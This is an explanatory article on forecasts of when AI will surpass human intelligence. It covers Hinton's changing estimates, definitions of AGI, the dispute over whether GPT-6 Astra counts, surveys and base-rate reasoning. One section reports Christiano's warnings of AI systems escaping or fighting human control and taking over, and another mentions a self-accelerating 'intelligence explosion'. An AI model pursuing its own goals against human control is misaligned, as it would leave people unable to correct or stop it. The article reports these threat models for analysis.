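# Will AI surpass human intelligence within twenty years? Expert probabilities, the reasoning behind them and the survey evidence

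## What does a probability that AI will surpass human intelligence by a given date assert?

Researchers, company heads and professional forecasters publish estimates, known as timelines, of when artificial intelligence will match or overtake people. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose work on neural networks underlies much of current AI, gave one in a television interview in June 2024, a year after he left Google to speak freely about the dangers of the technology. He saw a "50-50 chance" that AI "will get more intelligent than us in the next 20 years", as BNN Bloomberg reported in *'50-50 chance' that AI outsmarts humanity, Geoffrey Hinton says*.

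That sentence specifies an event (AI becomes more intelligent than people), a deadline (June 2044, twenty years after he spoke) and a probability (one half). It states no conditions, and Hinton did not say whether that probability already allows for wars, new laws or a collapse in funding.

### The event

He also did not define "more intelligent than us". Elsewhere in the interview he called GPT-4, the OpenAI model released in 2023, "quite a lot smarter" than GPT-3, because it correctly answered questions that the older model got wrong. He seems to picture a single scale of intelligence on which models approach and then surpass people. Other researchers have tried to specify the point on such a scale at which AI surpasses people, but the points they propose differ widely.

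The most common term is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which loosely means AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as people, though exact definitions vary. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". As Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* points out, this requires both breadth across kinds of work and enough autonomy to do it without a person directing every step. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, uses the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult as its standard and tests AI systems with the test batteries that psychologists use on people. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds puzzle tests for AI, defines AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as a system that can learn any skill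 a human can, as efficiently as a human does.

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI), a term used in surveys, sets a much higher bar. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, polled 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 and defined HLMI as arriving when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". "Every task" includes manual work, and the survey's milestones include folding laundry and wiring a house. "More cheaply" adds a condition about price, which is separate from intelligence. A machine that out-thought every living scientist but cost more to run than they earn would satisfy Hinton's sentence and fail the HLMI test. An earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom set a considerably lower bar for HLMI, defining it as machines that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical human.

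Full automation of labor (FAOL) is the point at which machines could be built to do every occupation, as opposed to every task, better and more cheaply than people. Grace and colleagues asked respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption, so FAOL does not require that anyone has lost a job. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted largely by language models and checked by researchers, wrongly describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so HLMI and FAOL should arrive at about the same time, yet respondents' forecasts for the two are decades apart.

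Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best human specialists in nearly all intellectual fields. In Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argues that the level and generality of intelligence are separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. He adds that many people who now talk about AGI mean what he would call superintelligence.

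Hinton's words fit any of these definitions, since "us" might mean a typical adult, the best expert in each field or humanity working together. In the interview he also worried about losing control and about competing chatbots that would leave people "in the dust", which suggests he meant something towards the strong end. The definition affects the probability because every superintelligence would also be an AGI in the loose sense. Anyone who gives superintelligence a probability of one half by 2044 therefore has to give AGI at least that much, and probably more.

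The probability also depends on when the event counts as having happened. Sarma and colleagues distinguish the first existence of a capability, probably inside the company that built it, from its wide deployment and from its measurable effects on society. These stages can be decades apart. After American factories adopted electricity, productivity across the sector did not rise for two to four decades, though software spreads faster than electrical wiring did. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs before 2045 could therefore both be right. Hinton's sentence reads most naturally as a claim about when the capability will first exist.

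### Whether it has already happened

By September 2026, a little over two years into Hinton's twenty-year period, some people believed that machines had already reached AGI. OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on September 3. At the launch briefing, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI but left users to judge whether Astra qualified, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). When asked whether this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). OpenAI did not claim in its launch materials that it had reached AGI.

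Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, was less guarded. Three days later he wrote "AGI has arrived," without defining the term. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) notes that Nvidia sold the chips on which OpenAI trained Astra and had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February. Those interests do not make him wrong, but he had already declared AGI achieved in March, before Astra existed, and by a modest test. According to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, he had in mind an AI agent that makes a briefly viral app worth a billion dollars, and he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero.

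Much of the argument over Astra concerned one benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, which places a system in small game-like worlds without instructions and measures how efficiently it works out the rules and the goal. Astra scored 62.7% under the standard conditions, where the model carries forward only the notes it writes down. It scored 99.9% in a setup that also preserves its hidden reasoning from one move to the next. In that setup, at its highest effort setting, it needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. ARC Prize called this a step change but declined to call Astra an AGI, because the test worlds are closed and rule-bound, unlike the real world.

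Some of the disagreement is about facts, and further testing could settle it. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and GPT-6 Astra cannot. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expected the model to have trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world, but he called this view very tentative because he had not had early access to the model.

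No test of Astra could settle other parts of the disagreement. Agüera y Arcas holds that AGI arrived with the first language models, and said so in print with Peter Norvig in 2023. Joscha Bach, who worked on AGI long before companies took up the term, says that a truly intelligent system would be far more compact than today's models and would learn from far less text. The two could agree on all of Astra's test scores and still disagree about whether AGI has already arrived. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked in Information Age what is meant by "generally smarter than humans", a phrase OpenAI has also used to define AGI: which humans, smarter at what, and with which tools?

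Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, examined a similar case before Astra appeared. He took the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and tested it against five families of definition. The claim held only under the family that counts task performance. It did not hold under definitions based on levels of capability, psychological test batteries or the efficiency of learning, and the result under the economic definition was undecided for lack of evidence that AI was replacing labour. One person chose the definitions and did the scoring, using sources from 2024 and 2025, so the individual results carry little weight now. Astra's efficiency on ARC-AGI-3 alone might change one of them. His main observation, which does not depend on the scoring, is that the definitions measure different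 quantities, so better data about a system may not make them agree.

The HLMI wording requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Neither Brockman nor Huang claimed that Astra does this, and on that reading the event Hinton forecast has not happened yet.

### The number

Hinton's 50% is a subjective probability, a measure of how strongly a person believes something given the information they have. It cannot be a frequency, like the share of heads in many throws of a fair coin, because the years 2024 to 2044 will happen only once. One way to interpret it is through bets. Someone whose probability is 50% should not care whether a prize depends on AI surpassing human intelligence by June 2044 or on a fair coin landing heads. Two people can read the same evidence, make no arithmetic errors and still hold different subjective probabilities.

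The missing conditions affect the number, because a conditional forecast applies only if its stated condition is met. Grace and colleagues asked for dates of HLMI on the assumption that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Sarma and colleagues largely assume that present trends in investment and improvement continue, and they list what might interrupt them: a technical plateau, shortages of computing power, tighter credit, public backlash, or regulation. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 50% without such a disruption and 10% with one, and puts the chance of a disruption at 20%. The unconditional probability is then 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. Hinton urged governments to slow AI development in the same interview in which he gave his probability of one half, but he did not say whether that figure already includes the chance that they will.

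The probability that AI will surpass human intelligence by a given date is cumulative. It is the chance that this happens at any time up to that date, so it can only stay level or rise as the date moves later. A complete forecast is a curve that gives this probability for every date, and the median year is the year in which the curve crosses 50%. Hinton's sentence, read literally, puts the median year at 2044 but gives no other point on the curve.

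Two forecasters can both give a 50% chance that AI will surpass human intelligence within twenty years and still disagree about when it is likely to happen. Suppose the first thinks that the chance of a breakthrough is the same every year, provided it has not already happened. That yearly chance, p, must satisfy (1 − p)²⁰ = 0.5, which makes p about 3.4%. (Twenty times 3.4% is 68%, more than 50%, because a later year's chance applies only if the breakthrough has not already happened.) Suppose the second expects steady progress towards a known distance and represents the arrival date with a bell curve centred on year twenty, with a standard deviation of five years. This forecaster puts about two thirds of the probability between years fifteen and twenty-five.

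| Years after the forecast | Same chance every year | Bell curve centred on year 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 29% | 2% |
| 15 | 41% | 16% |
| 20 | 50% | 50% |
| 30 | 65% | 98% |

Over the next decade, the first forecast gives nearly one chance in three and the second gives one in forty-four, a large difference for anyone who has to plan for that period. If ten years pass without the event, the first forecaster has learned nothing about the yearly chance and can make the same forecast for the following twenty years. The second must now put the chance for those twenty years at about 98%. The two would also see the dispute over Astra differently. A forecaster who started in June 2024 with a constant yearly chance would have given the event a 7 or 8% probability of happening by September 2026, so a claim of arrival would be an ordinary surprise. Under the bell curve, such a claim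 would come close to refuting the forecast.

Survey designers address this problem by asking each respondent for several points. Grace and colleagues asked either for the years by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving, or for its chances of arriving by three fixed dates, usually ten, twenty and fifty years ahead. They fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. In autumn 2023, the average gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. A constant yearly chance with the same median year gives about 11% by 2027, while a bell curve like the one above gives almost zero. The average combines the answers of people who disagree sharply, so it may not match any one person's view. But it includes a 10% chance of arrival by 2027, which the median year alone does not show.

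## Who has given such estimates, and how have they changed?

Hinton began giving estimates a year before the June 2024 interview and has revised them several times since. Some are ranges of years, two are probabilities, and others are remarks about what might happen, so comparing them takes some care.

### Hinton's estimates

For most of his career, Hinton believed that machines smarter than people were a distant prospect. In May 2023, when he had just abandoned that belief, he told the New York Times, "I thought it was 30 to 50 years or even longer away" (quoted in Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers*). Later that month he told NPR, in an interview carried by KBIA (2023), that he had thought so "for a long time". He did not date the belief in either remark. Thirty to fifty years from 2010 is 2040 to 2060, but from 2020 it is 2050 to 2070, so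 the size of his change of mind in 2023 is uncertain by about a decade.

He gave several versions of his new view within a month. On May 3, he told a Twitter user who had asked how soon AI would become smarter than a human, "I now predict 5 to 20 years but without much confidence," and added that he might be wrong. *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers*, in Smithsonian Magazine, gave the same range. A day later, Hamilton (2023), in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says he’s scared tech will get smarter*, quoted his remark to MIT Technology Review that AI systems were "very close to it now". In the NPR interview, he said that AI with greater general intelligence than a person was "maybe only five years" away. These answers are compatible because five years is the low end of the range he gave on Twitter, but someone who heard only the radio interview would expect such AI in 2028, although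 his range extended to 2043.

In the Romanes Lecture at Oxford in February 2024, Geoffrey Hinton said that AI would get smarter than people within twenty years "with a probability of 0.5" and would "probably" be much smarter within a hundred. People who quote the first half of that sentence rarely include the second. Hinton was distinguishing between AI overtaking people and AI overtaking them by a wide margin, and he allowed for a long gap between the two.

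Analytics India Magazine's *Superintelligence Timeline Now Shrinks to 20 Years* presented the lecture as a further shortening of his forecast. The new forecast was shorter than his earlier one of thirty to fifty years, but it may have been longer than the "5 to 20 years" he had given nine months before the lecture. If he had meant an 80% chance of arrival within that range and 10% on either side, he had given AI a 90% chance of overtaking people by May 2043. In the lecture he gave it only a 50% chance by February 2044. Either he had become much more cautious in between, or his range was looser than forecasters' ranges usually are and left out about half the probability. His later statements favour the second explanation, because he went back to ranges of about the same length after giving the 50% estimate.

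In the June 2024 television interview, he repeated the figure from the lecture. That December he said most experts expected AI to become smarter than people within about twenty years, without giving a new forecast of his own.

According to PPC Land's *AI pioneer warns of superintelligence takeover within next two decades*, he gave CBS a range of 4 to 19 years in April 2025. Both ends were a year lower than in 2023. He also saw "a good chance" that it would take ten years or less, which was new. By August he had returned to his 2023 range, saying in the CNN Business article *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive* (2025) that "a reasonable bet is sometime between five and 20 years". Late in the year, in a conversation with the US senator Bernie Sanders, he compared forecasting AI to driving in fog. Fortune quoted him as saying that the next year or two were visible,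 but "10 years out, we have no idea". He was talking mainly about jobs, though the caution would also apply to the far end of his ranges.

His 2026 statements are more varied. At a conference in New York in late May, he predicted that AI would outstrip the world's best mathematicians within a decade. *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that he also expected AI to catch up with Albert Einstein, "maybe not in the next few years" but within about twenty. These are narrower and in some ways harder tests than being smarter than people in general, so he could consistently expect AI to take twenty years to match Einstein but far less to surpass a typical adult.

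In November Hinton told the American television programme Firing Line that AI could become more intelligent than people in 3 to 10 years, according to a Hindi news agency report published by the Indian newspaper Amar Ujala (2026). The report paraphrases him inconsistently. AI becomes more intelligent than humans in its summary, but far more intelligent in its main text, and only if nobody brings the technology under strict control. If that condition is his own, it matters, because his probability of one half was unconditional. But the reporter may equally have added it to link Hinton's forecast to his call for regulation. The upper end of the range has better support, because he also gave ten years in a remark to journalists that month.

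| When he said it | Estimate | Event | Years this implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2023 (recalled in May 2023) | 30 to 50 years or longer | AI smarter than people | Unclear |
| May 2023 | 5 to 20 years | AI smarter than people | 2028 to 2043 |
| February 2024 | Probability of 0.5 within 20 years | AI smarter than people | Median year 2044 |
| June 2024 | "50-50" within 20 years | AI more intelligent than people | Median year 2044 |
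| April 2025 | 4 to 19 years | Superintelligence | 2029 to 2044 |
| August 2025 | 5 to 20 years | AGI | 2030 to 2045 |
| May 2026 | Within about 20 years | AI on a level with Einstein | By 2046 |
| November 2026 | 3 to 10 years | AI more intelligent than people | 2029 to 2036 |

In calendar years, the latest date in the range he considers likely stayed between 2043 and 2045 from 2023 to 2025, but had fallen to 2036 by November 2026. The earliest date has hardly moved and is now slightly later than it was in 2023. If he had kept to his forecast of May 2023, he would have said in November 2026 that AI would overtake people in one and a half to sixteen and a half years, but he said three to ten. Field (2026), in *‘Sock puppets’*, reported him as conceding that month that superintelligence is closer than he ever believed. That fits the change in his latest date, but he was already naming 2028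 as a possibility in 2023.

In 2024 he gave a probability of one half that AI would overtake people within twenty years, and he has not given a new one. His ranges then seem to have been loose, with about half the probability falling before the end of the range. If they still are, his median year has moved from 2044 to about 2036. If he now uses ranges as forecasters usually do, his median is earlier still. Either way, his probability that this happens by June 2044 is now well above one half, so "fifty-fifty within twenty years" poorly describes what he believed at the end of 2026.

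The events in the table are probably more alike than they look. In the CNN article he contrasted his estimate for AGI with his old view of thirty to fifty years, which in 2023 he had given for AI smarter than people. In an October 2026 Guardian interview, quoted in Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’*, he said that "superintelligence means smarter than people" and that the word had "a very clear meaning". He thus seems to use "AGI", "smarter than people" and "superintelligence" for much the same thing. Most researchers use "superintelligence" for something much stronger, so his dates for it are less bold than the same dates would be from them.

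### The eighteen months

The shortest timeline that people now associate with Hinton comes from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. Christiano runs the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026. From November 9 to 11, 2026, he gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, an annual series that Hinton co-founded.

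On the last day of the lectures, Hinton told reporters that he had been frightening other people by saying AI might become smarter than us within ten years. Then he went to Christiano's lectures and heard that "this stuff might happen in the next 18 months", which he called terrifying. Freedom Bunker's *That’s Terrifying* (2026) has the fullest version of the remark, and Digi24's *„Nașul AI” îi va avertiza pe liderii UE*, a Romanian report, credits it to The Telegraph. In the remark, Hinton only passed on what Christiano had told the audience and said how it made him feel, although a post on X that Freedom Bunker reproduced claimed that Christiano had convinced him of the shorter timeline.

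Christiano was also talking about a different event. At an October press session covered in BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*, he saw "a real chance" that within about six to eighteen months AI systems would exist that humanity could hardly defeat if they tried to escape or fight human control. In his first lecture he spoke of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" and of meaningful risk within six to twelve months. In the transcript published as 80,000 Hours' *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he defines a takeover as AI systems pursuing goals of their own and deciding what happens on Earth, with anyone who wanted to stop them as helpless as a person trying to stop the US military.

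A very large number of fast AI systems that are good at hacking might overpower human institutions while still being worse than people at many kinds of thinking. A system could also surpass every human intellectually but be neither able nor inclined to take control. In his lectures, Christiano gave a longer period for the event closest to Hinton's. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he told his audience on the second evening that, if progress since 2018 is any guide, the world could in four years have billions of AI systems that outperform the best humans at everything. That is a stronger event than AI becoming smarter than people, and four years is within Hinton's range of three to ten.

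Christiano's short periods are also not medians. He said in the first lecture that much of the risk lay beyond the next few months, and a "material" risk within eighteen months could be a chance of a few per cent or of thirty. His only rough figure there, a coin flip, was for a takeover if companies built AI as fast as they could. Hinton gave even odds that AI would outsmart people within twenty years, whereas Christiano worried that people could lose control of it in as little as eighteen months, so the gap between the two periods doesn't show that forecasts have shortened.

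Hinton had said he would pass the warning on to the leaders of the EU's member states, whom he addressed in Dublin on November 13. Micheál Martin, the Irish premier, and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, described the session afterwards. In LBC's account, *AI should be for benefit rather than ‘ruination’ of mankind*, they spoke of "enormous risks", testing before release and global regulation, and neither gave a figure in years.

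### Other researchers and company heads

Hinton's credentials for forecasting AI include shares of the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, though not everyone agrees that these are the right credentials. When Hinton gave his first estimates in May 2023, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell suggested asking cognitive scientists, who study human intelligence, instead of AI researchers. "I am a cognitive scientist," he answered. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with him, has also worked on neural networks for decades but expects AI to surpass human intelligence much later. In 2024, when Hinton gave even odds of this happening within twenty years, LeCun's estimate was "years, if not decades".

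Analytics India Magazine published that estimate alongside two from company heads. Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, said one year, and Jensen Huang, who then ran Nvidia, said five. The magazine labelled all three as estimates for superintelligence but did not record how the speakers defined the word. The table below lists the three with statements from autumn 2026, including the claims of arrival that followed the release of GPT-6 Astra.

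| Speaker | Date | Event | What the speaker gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | 2024 | Superintelligence, undefined | One year |
| Jensen Huang | 2024 | Superintelligence, undefined | Five years |
| Yann LeCun | 2024 | Superintelligence, undefined | "Years, if not decades" |
| Greg Brockman, OpenAI | September 2026 | AGI | Already reached, as a personal belief |
| Jensen Huang | September 2026 | AGI, undefined | Already arrived |
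| Gary Marcus | September 2026 | AGI | No date; tentative doubts about GPT-6 Astra |
| Paul Christiano | October 2026 | AI that humanity could hardly defeat | "A real chance" within 6 to 18 months |
| Paul Christiano | November 2026 | AI better than the best humans at everything | Possible within four years |

None of these speakers gave a numerical probability. Musk and Huang named a single period, which might be a median, a best guess or the earliest date they thought plausible. Christiano's "real chance" signals uncertainty, but readers will assign very different probabilities to it. Although incomplete, a probability of one half with a deadline is more precise than anything else in the table.

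Huang's two entries show how much an estimate can depend on the event being predicted. In 2024 he expected superintelligence in five years, or 2029. In September 2026 he announced that AGI had arrived. He gave no definition in either year, so nobody can tell whether AI progressed faster than he expected or he was describing a lesser achievement.

The sceptics' views are harder to express as dates. LeCun has argued that superintelligence will not arrive at any identifiable moment, which would make a precise date meaningless as well as difficult to give. Lichtenberg reported that after Hinton told the New York conference that companies were creating a new kind of being, Marcus replied that language models are "interactive fiction" trained to predict how real beings use language. That view does not imply a date, because someone who holds it could still think that another kind of AI will overtake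 people by 2044. Published dates will therefore tend to suggest shorter timelines than expert opinion as a whole, because many sceptics, unlike people who expect AI soon, have no date to give.

Several people who are reluctant to estimate when AI will surpass human intelligence will still estimate the chance that it causes disaster. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The BBC then asked Hinton whether the chance of this within ten years was greater than 10%. NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026) reported that he replied "Nobody knows how to estimate it", but that 10% seemed to him "not an unreasonable estimate". Anyone who gives AI a 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade must also think there is at least a 10% chance that AI capable of doing so will exist by then, though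 they may think the chance is much higher.

Like Huang, Musk and Brockman have a financial interest in short timelines, because their companies raise capital on the promise of more powerful AI. But these interests do not always favour alarm. Saying that powerful AI has arrived helps Huang sell chips, but warning of catastrophe invites regulation. Huang dismissed a 10% figure that Hinton gave for the risk from AI as "not grounded on science", and said that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong. Freedom Bunker argued that regulation could instead benefit the largest AI companies, because rules that slow AI down would also hold back smaller competitors that release their models for anyone to run.

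Leaving Google removed Hinton's most obvious conflict of interest, but he has other commitments. He co-founded the AI Safety Foundation, which produces the Hinton Lectures, and he was discussing a forthcoming book when he gave Firing Line his range of three to ten years. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and on the committee that has the final say over OpenAI's releases, though he gave the lectures in a personal capacity and argued in them that AI developers should probably slow down. That advice runs against the commercial interest of the company he helps to oversee, which is some reason to think his dates are sincere, though it has no bearing on their accuracy.

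## What reasoning leads a person to a number such as one half?

Some published dates have almost no reasoning behind them. The World Economic Forum (2018) published answers from experts at an AI conference who were asked, mostly for fun, to name a date for human-level AI. Marek Rosa said he had no idea, but would say ten years because "anything can happen in ten years". Another participant said "Maybe 20?" Hinton's estimate of one half has more reasoning behind it, including an argument about computers and brains that he has made in much the same form since 2023.

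### Hinton's argument from digital computation

Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, starts from a difference in hardware. A neural network stores its knowledge in its weights, the strengths of the connections between its units. In a digital computer these are numbers, so any suitable machine can run the same network, and the knowledge survives if one machine breaks. A brain's connection strengths work only in that brain, so its knowledge is lost when it dies unless the person has taught someone else, who must learn by imitation, which is slow.

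Identical copies can also pool what they learn. Thousands of copies can each study different data, work out how their own weights should change, and then all adopt the average of the changes. Hinton estimated that copies with a trillion connections exchange about a trillion bits of information this way, in a remark quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*. The abstract of his June 2025 talk, in the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, describes digital systems as "millions of times" better than people at sharing information.

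Digital networks can also learn by backpropagation, a procedure that calculates how much each weight contributed to an error and adjusts all the weights to reduce it. Hinton thinks backpropagation scales much better than any method yet found for brain-like hardware. According to Analytics India Magazine, he said in the Romanes Lecture that GPT-4 had about 2% as many connections as a person but thousands of times more knowledge. The drawback is that digital computation needs so much energy that, in his view, it could never have evolved.

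In the June 2024 television interview with BNN Bloomberg, he gave two further reasons: models become more intelligent "just by making them bigger", and scientific breakthroughs will add to that.

This is a serious case for thinking that AI will overtake people eventually, but it does not establish a date. Gardels, the editor of Noema Magazine, summarised the Romanes Lecture as the claim that digital computation will "one day prevail". To estimate when, a forecaster would also have to know how far current systems are from human intelligence and how fast they are closing the gap.

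Most of the premises are also old. Digital computers could always copy weights, and Hinton helped to introduce backpropagation in the 1980s. Yet according to the University of Oxford's *Romanes Lecture* (2024), he used to think that superintelligence might take up to a century. In 2023 he stopped assuming that the brain was much better than existing models and came to believe that the models were already as good or close to it. That is a reason to expect AI to overtake people sooner, but it doesn't show how many years sooner.

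Knowledge also differs from intelligence. By Hinton's account, chatbots already knew thousands of times more than any one person in 2023, when he still expected AI to need 5 to 20 years to become smarter than people. A huge advantage in acquiring knowledge had therefore not been enough, and the argument does not establish how large an advantage would be enough.

His dates have changed while the argument has stayed the same, so something else must explain the change, and measured progress may be part of it. In December 2025 he told CNN that the length of task AI can complete doubles about every seven months (Fortune, 2025). One can estimate a date from a trend like that, but only after deciding what length of task would count as surpassing human intelligence.

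### Base rates

A forecaster who distrusts arguments about brains and machines can start from a base rate, meaning how often comparable events have happened. Nobody has yet built a system that most researchers accept as AGI, so the record consists of failures. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised the rule of succession for such cases. It treats each year as an attempt with the same unknown chance of success, and assumes at the outset that every value of that chance between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After n failures, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is 1/(n + 2).

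AI research began as a field in 1956, at a workshop at Dartmouth College, which makes 70 failures by 2026. The chance of another failure is 71/72 in the first year, 72/73 in the second, and so on for twenty years:

71/72 × 72/73 × … × 90/91 = 71/91

The chance of success within those twenty years is therefore 20/91, or about 22%. For Hinton in 2024, with 68 failures, it was 20/89, also about 22%, which is less than half his own figure.

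The result depends heavily on the starting date. Under Laplace's rule, the chance of success reaches 50% over a future period one year longer than the run of failures so far. A forecaster in 2024 would therefore have to start counting in 2005 to get one half within twenty years. Someone who thinks serious work on AGI began in 2012, when deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) took over image recognition, would get 20/33, or 61%.

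Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, found worse problems with the rule, which implies that AI researchers had a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance in their first ten. Counting each month as an attempt, instead of each year, raises the ten-year chance to 99%, although nothing about AI has changed. The 61% above is badly distorted by these problems, because twelve failures have done little to correct such an optimistic starting assumption.

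Davidson also assumes repeated attempts but lets the forecaster choose the chance of success on the first one. If that chance is 1/N, then in his preferred version the chance of success in the next m years, after n failures, is m/(N − 1 + n + m). Setting N to 2 gives Laplace's rule. Davidson favours an N between 100 and 1,000, with 300 as his central value. He based this range partly on the history of ambitious technologies, including eleven scientific and technological advances that took a median of 75 years. He calls all his arguments for the range fairly weak. With N at 300 and a start in 1956, he gets a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. The same formula gives 20/389, about 5%, for the twenty years from 2026.

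He then varies the starting date and what counts as one trial. One alternative start is 2000, roughly when researchers could first afford as much computing power as he attributes to the brain. A trial can also be a given percentage increase in the total work done by AI researchers, or in the computing power used for the largest AI systems.

| What counts as an attempt | AGI by 2036, central first-trial chance | High first-trial chance | High first-trial chance, counting from 2000 |
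|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Growth in researchers' work | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Growth in computing power | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The probabilities in the lower rows are higher because Davidson expected research and computing power to grow quickly, so that many attempts would be made within a few years. His overall estimate, which combines these versions and gives an initial weight of 10% to the possibility that AGI can never be built, is about 8% by 2036 (plausible range 1–18%) and 20% by 2100 (5–35%). By AGI he means programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

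These figures are far below Hinton's, but they give little support for dismissing AGI because seventy years of research have failed to produce it. If the chance of success in the first year of research was only 1 in 300, a forecaster should expect decades of failure, and those decades hardly change the estimate. Davidson found that a probability much below 5% by 2036 would have to come mainly from a belief, held before research began, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

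A forecaster who sees rapid progress in AI has good reason to move away from these numbers, because Davidson deliberately left that progress out. He asks what someone could reasonably believe if they had been isolated since 1956 and told each year only how much effort and computing power had gone into AI and whether AGI had arrived. That person would not know about GPT-4, so in the calendar-year version 2023 counts only as another year without AGI and slightly lowers the chance of success. In 2021 Davidson thought that leaving out the state of the technology made his near-term figures too high, since the best systems then fell far short of AGI. By 2026 the same omission could easily make them too low.

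Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, shows how strong the evidence must be to raise a base rate to one half. For a starting probability of 22% (odds of 20 to 71), the progress seen so far must be about three and a half times as likely if AGI will arrive within twenty years as if it will not. For a starting probability of 5%, it must be about eighteen times as likely. A forecaster who thinks that fluent chatbots would have appeared long before AGI in any case will judge this progress about equally likely either way and stay near the base rate.

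### Splitting the question

Another approach is to break the question into parts that are easier to judge. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards), did this in *Creating Human-level AI*, a set of undated slides that appear to be from about 2015. He first concludes that human-level AI is possible, because people are biological machines that researchers will eventually understand. He then gives a 90% chance that it will happen at some point, since the economic incentives are strong and only something like humanity's self-destruction would prevent it. Finally, he gives a 25% chance that it will happen by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2040.

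That leaves 40% for some time after 2040. If human-level AI arrives eventually, the chance that it comes by 2040 is 0.5/0.9, or 56%. Sutton calls the dates an educated guess. He points to computing power per dollar, which he says doubles every 18 months, and to chess, Go, language and vision, where large amounts of computation beat methods built on human ideas. He does not show why this evidence supports 2040 rather than 2030 or 2060.

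Sutton still gave 25% by 2030 and 50% by 2040 about a decade later, according to BetaKit's *New Turing Award winner Richard Sutton calls doomers “out of line”*. Keeping the same figures for that long amounts to becoming more optimistic. Suppose that in 2015 he had put 15% on arrival by 2025. When 2025 passed without it, he would have had to spread that 15% over the remaining possibilities, leaving about 12% by 2030 and 41% by 2040. To return to 25% and 50%, he must either have seen better progress than he expected or not have revisited the numbers.

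The same slides extend a trend in the strength of Go programs, which suggests that a computer would become world champion in 2025. AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the world's top-ranked player eight years earlier, in 2017. It combined search with deep learning, a change of method that the chart could not have shown in advance. The breakthroughs Hinton expects would likewise make progress faster than present trends suggest, though he cannot say when they will come.

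Sarma and colleagues point out that people with the same training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines. One question that divides them is whether present methods are enough. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that they are, a 70% chance of AI surpassing people within twenty years if so, and a 20% chance if not. The total is 50% (0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 20%). Another forecaster might agree on the 70% but give present methods only a 20% chance of being enough. If this forecaster thinks a better method will probably turn up soon, and so gives a 45% chance of success in time if present methods fall short, the total is also 50% (0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 45%). Hinton and Sutton may differ in roughly this way, since Sutton told BetaKit that he doubts language models will lead to full intelligence.

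Forecasters also disagree about whether AI will speed up its own development. In *The window for action may close*, Stan (2026) reported a warning from Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic that automating AI research could set off an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems design better ones faster and faster. Suppose that surpassing people takes ten more generations of AI at two years each, or twenty years in all. If each generation cuts the time needed for the next by a fifth, the total falls to about nine years. If the remaining problems get harder and each generation takes a fifth longer than the last, the total rises to about 52 years.

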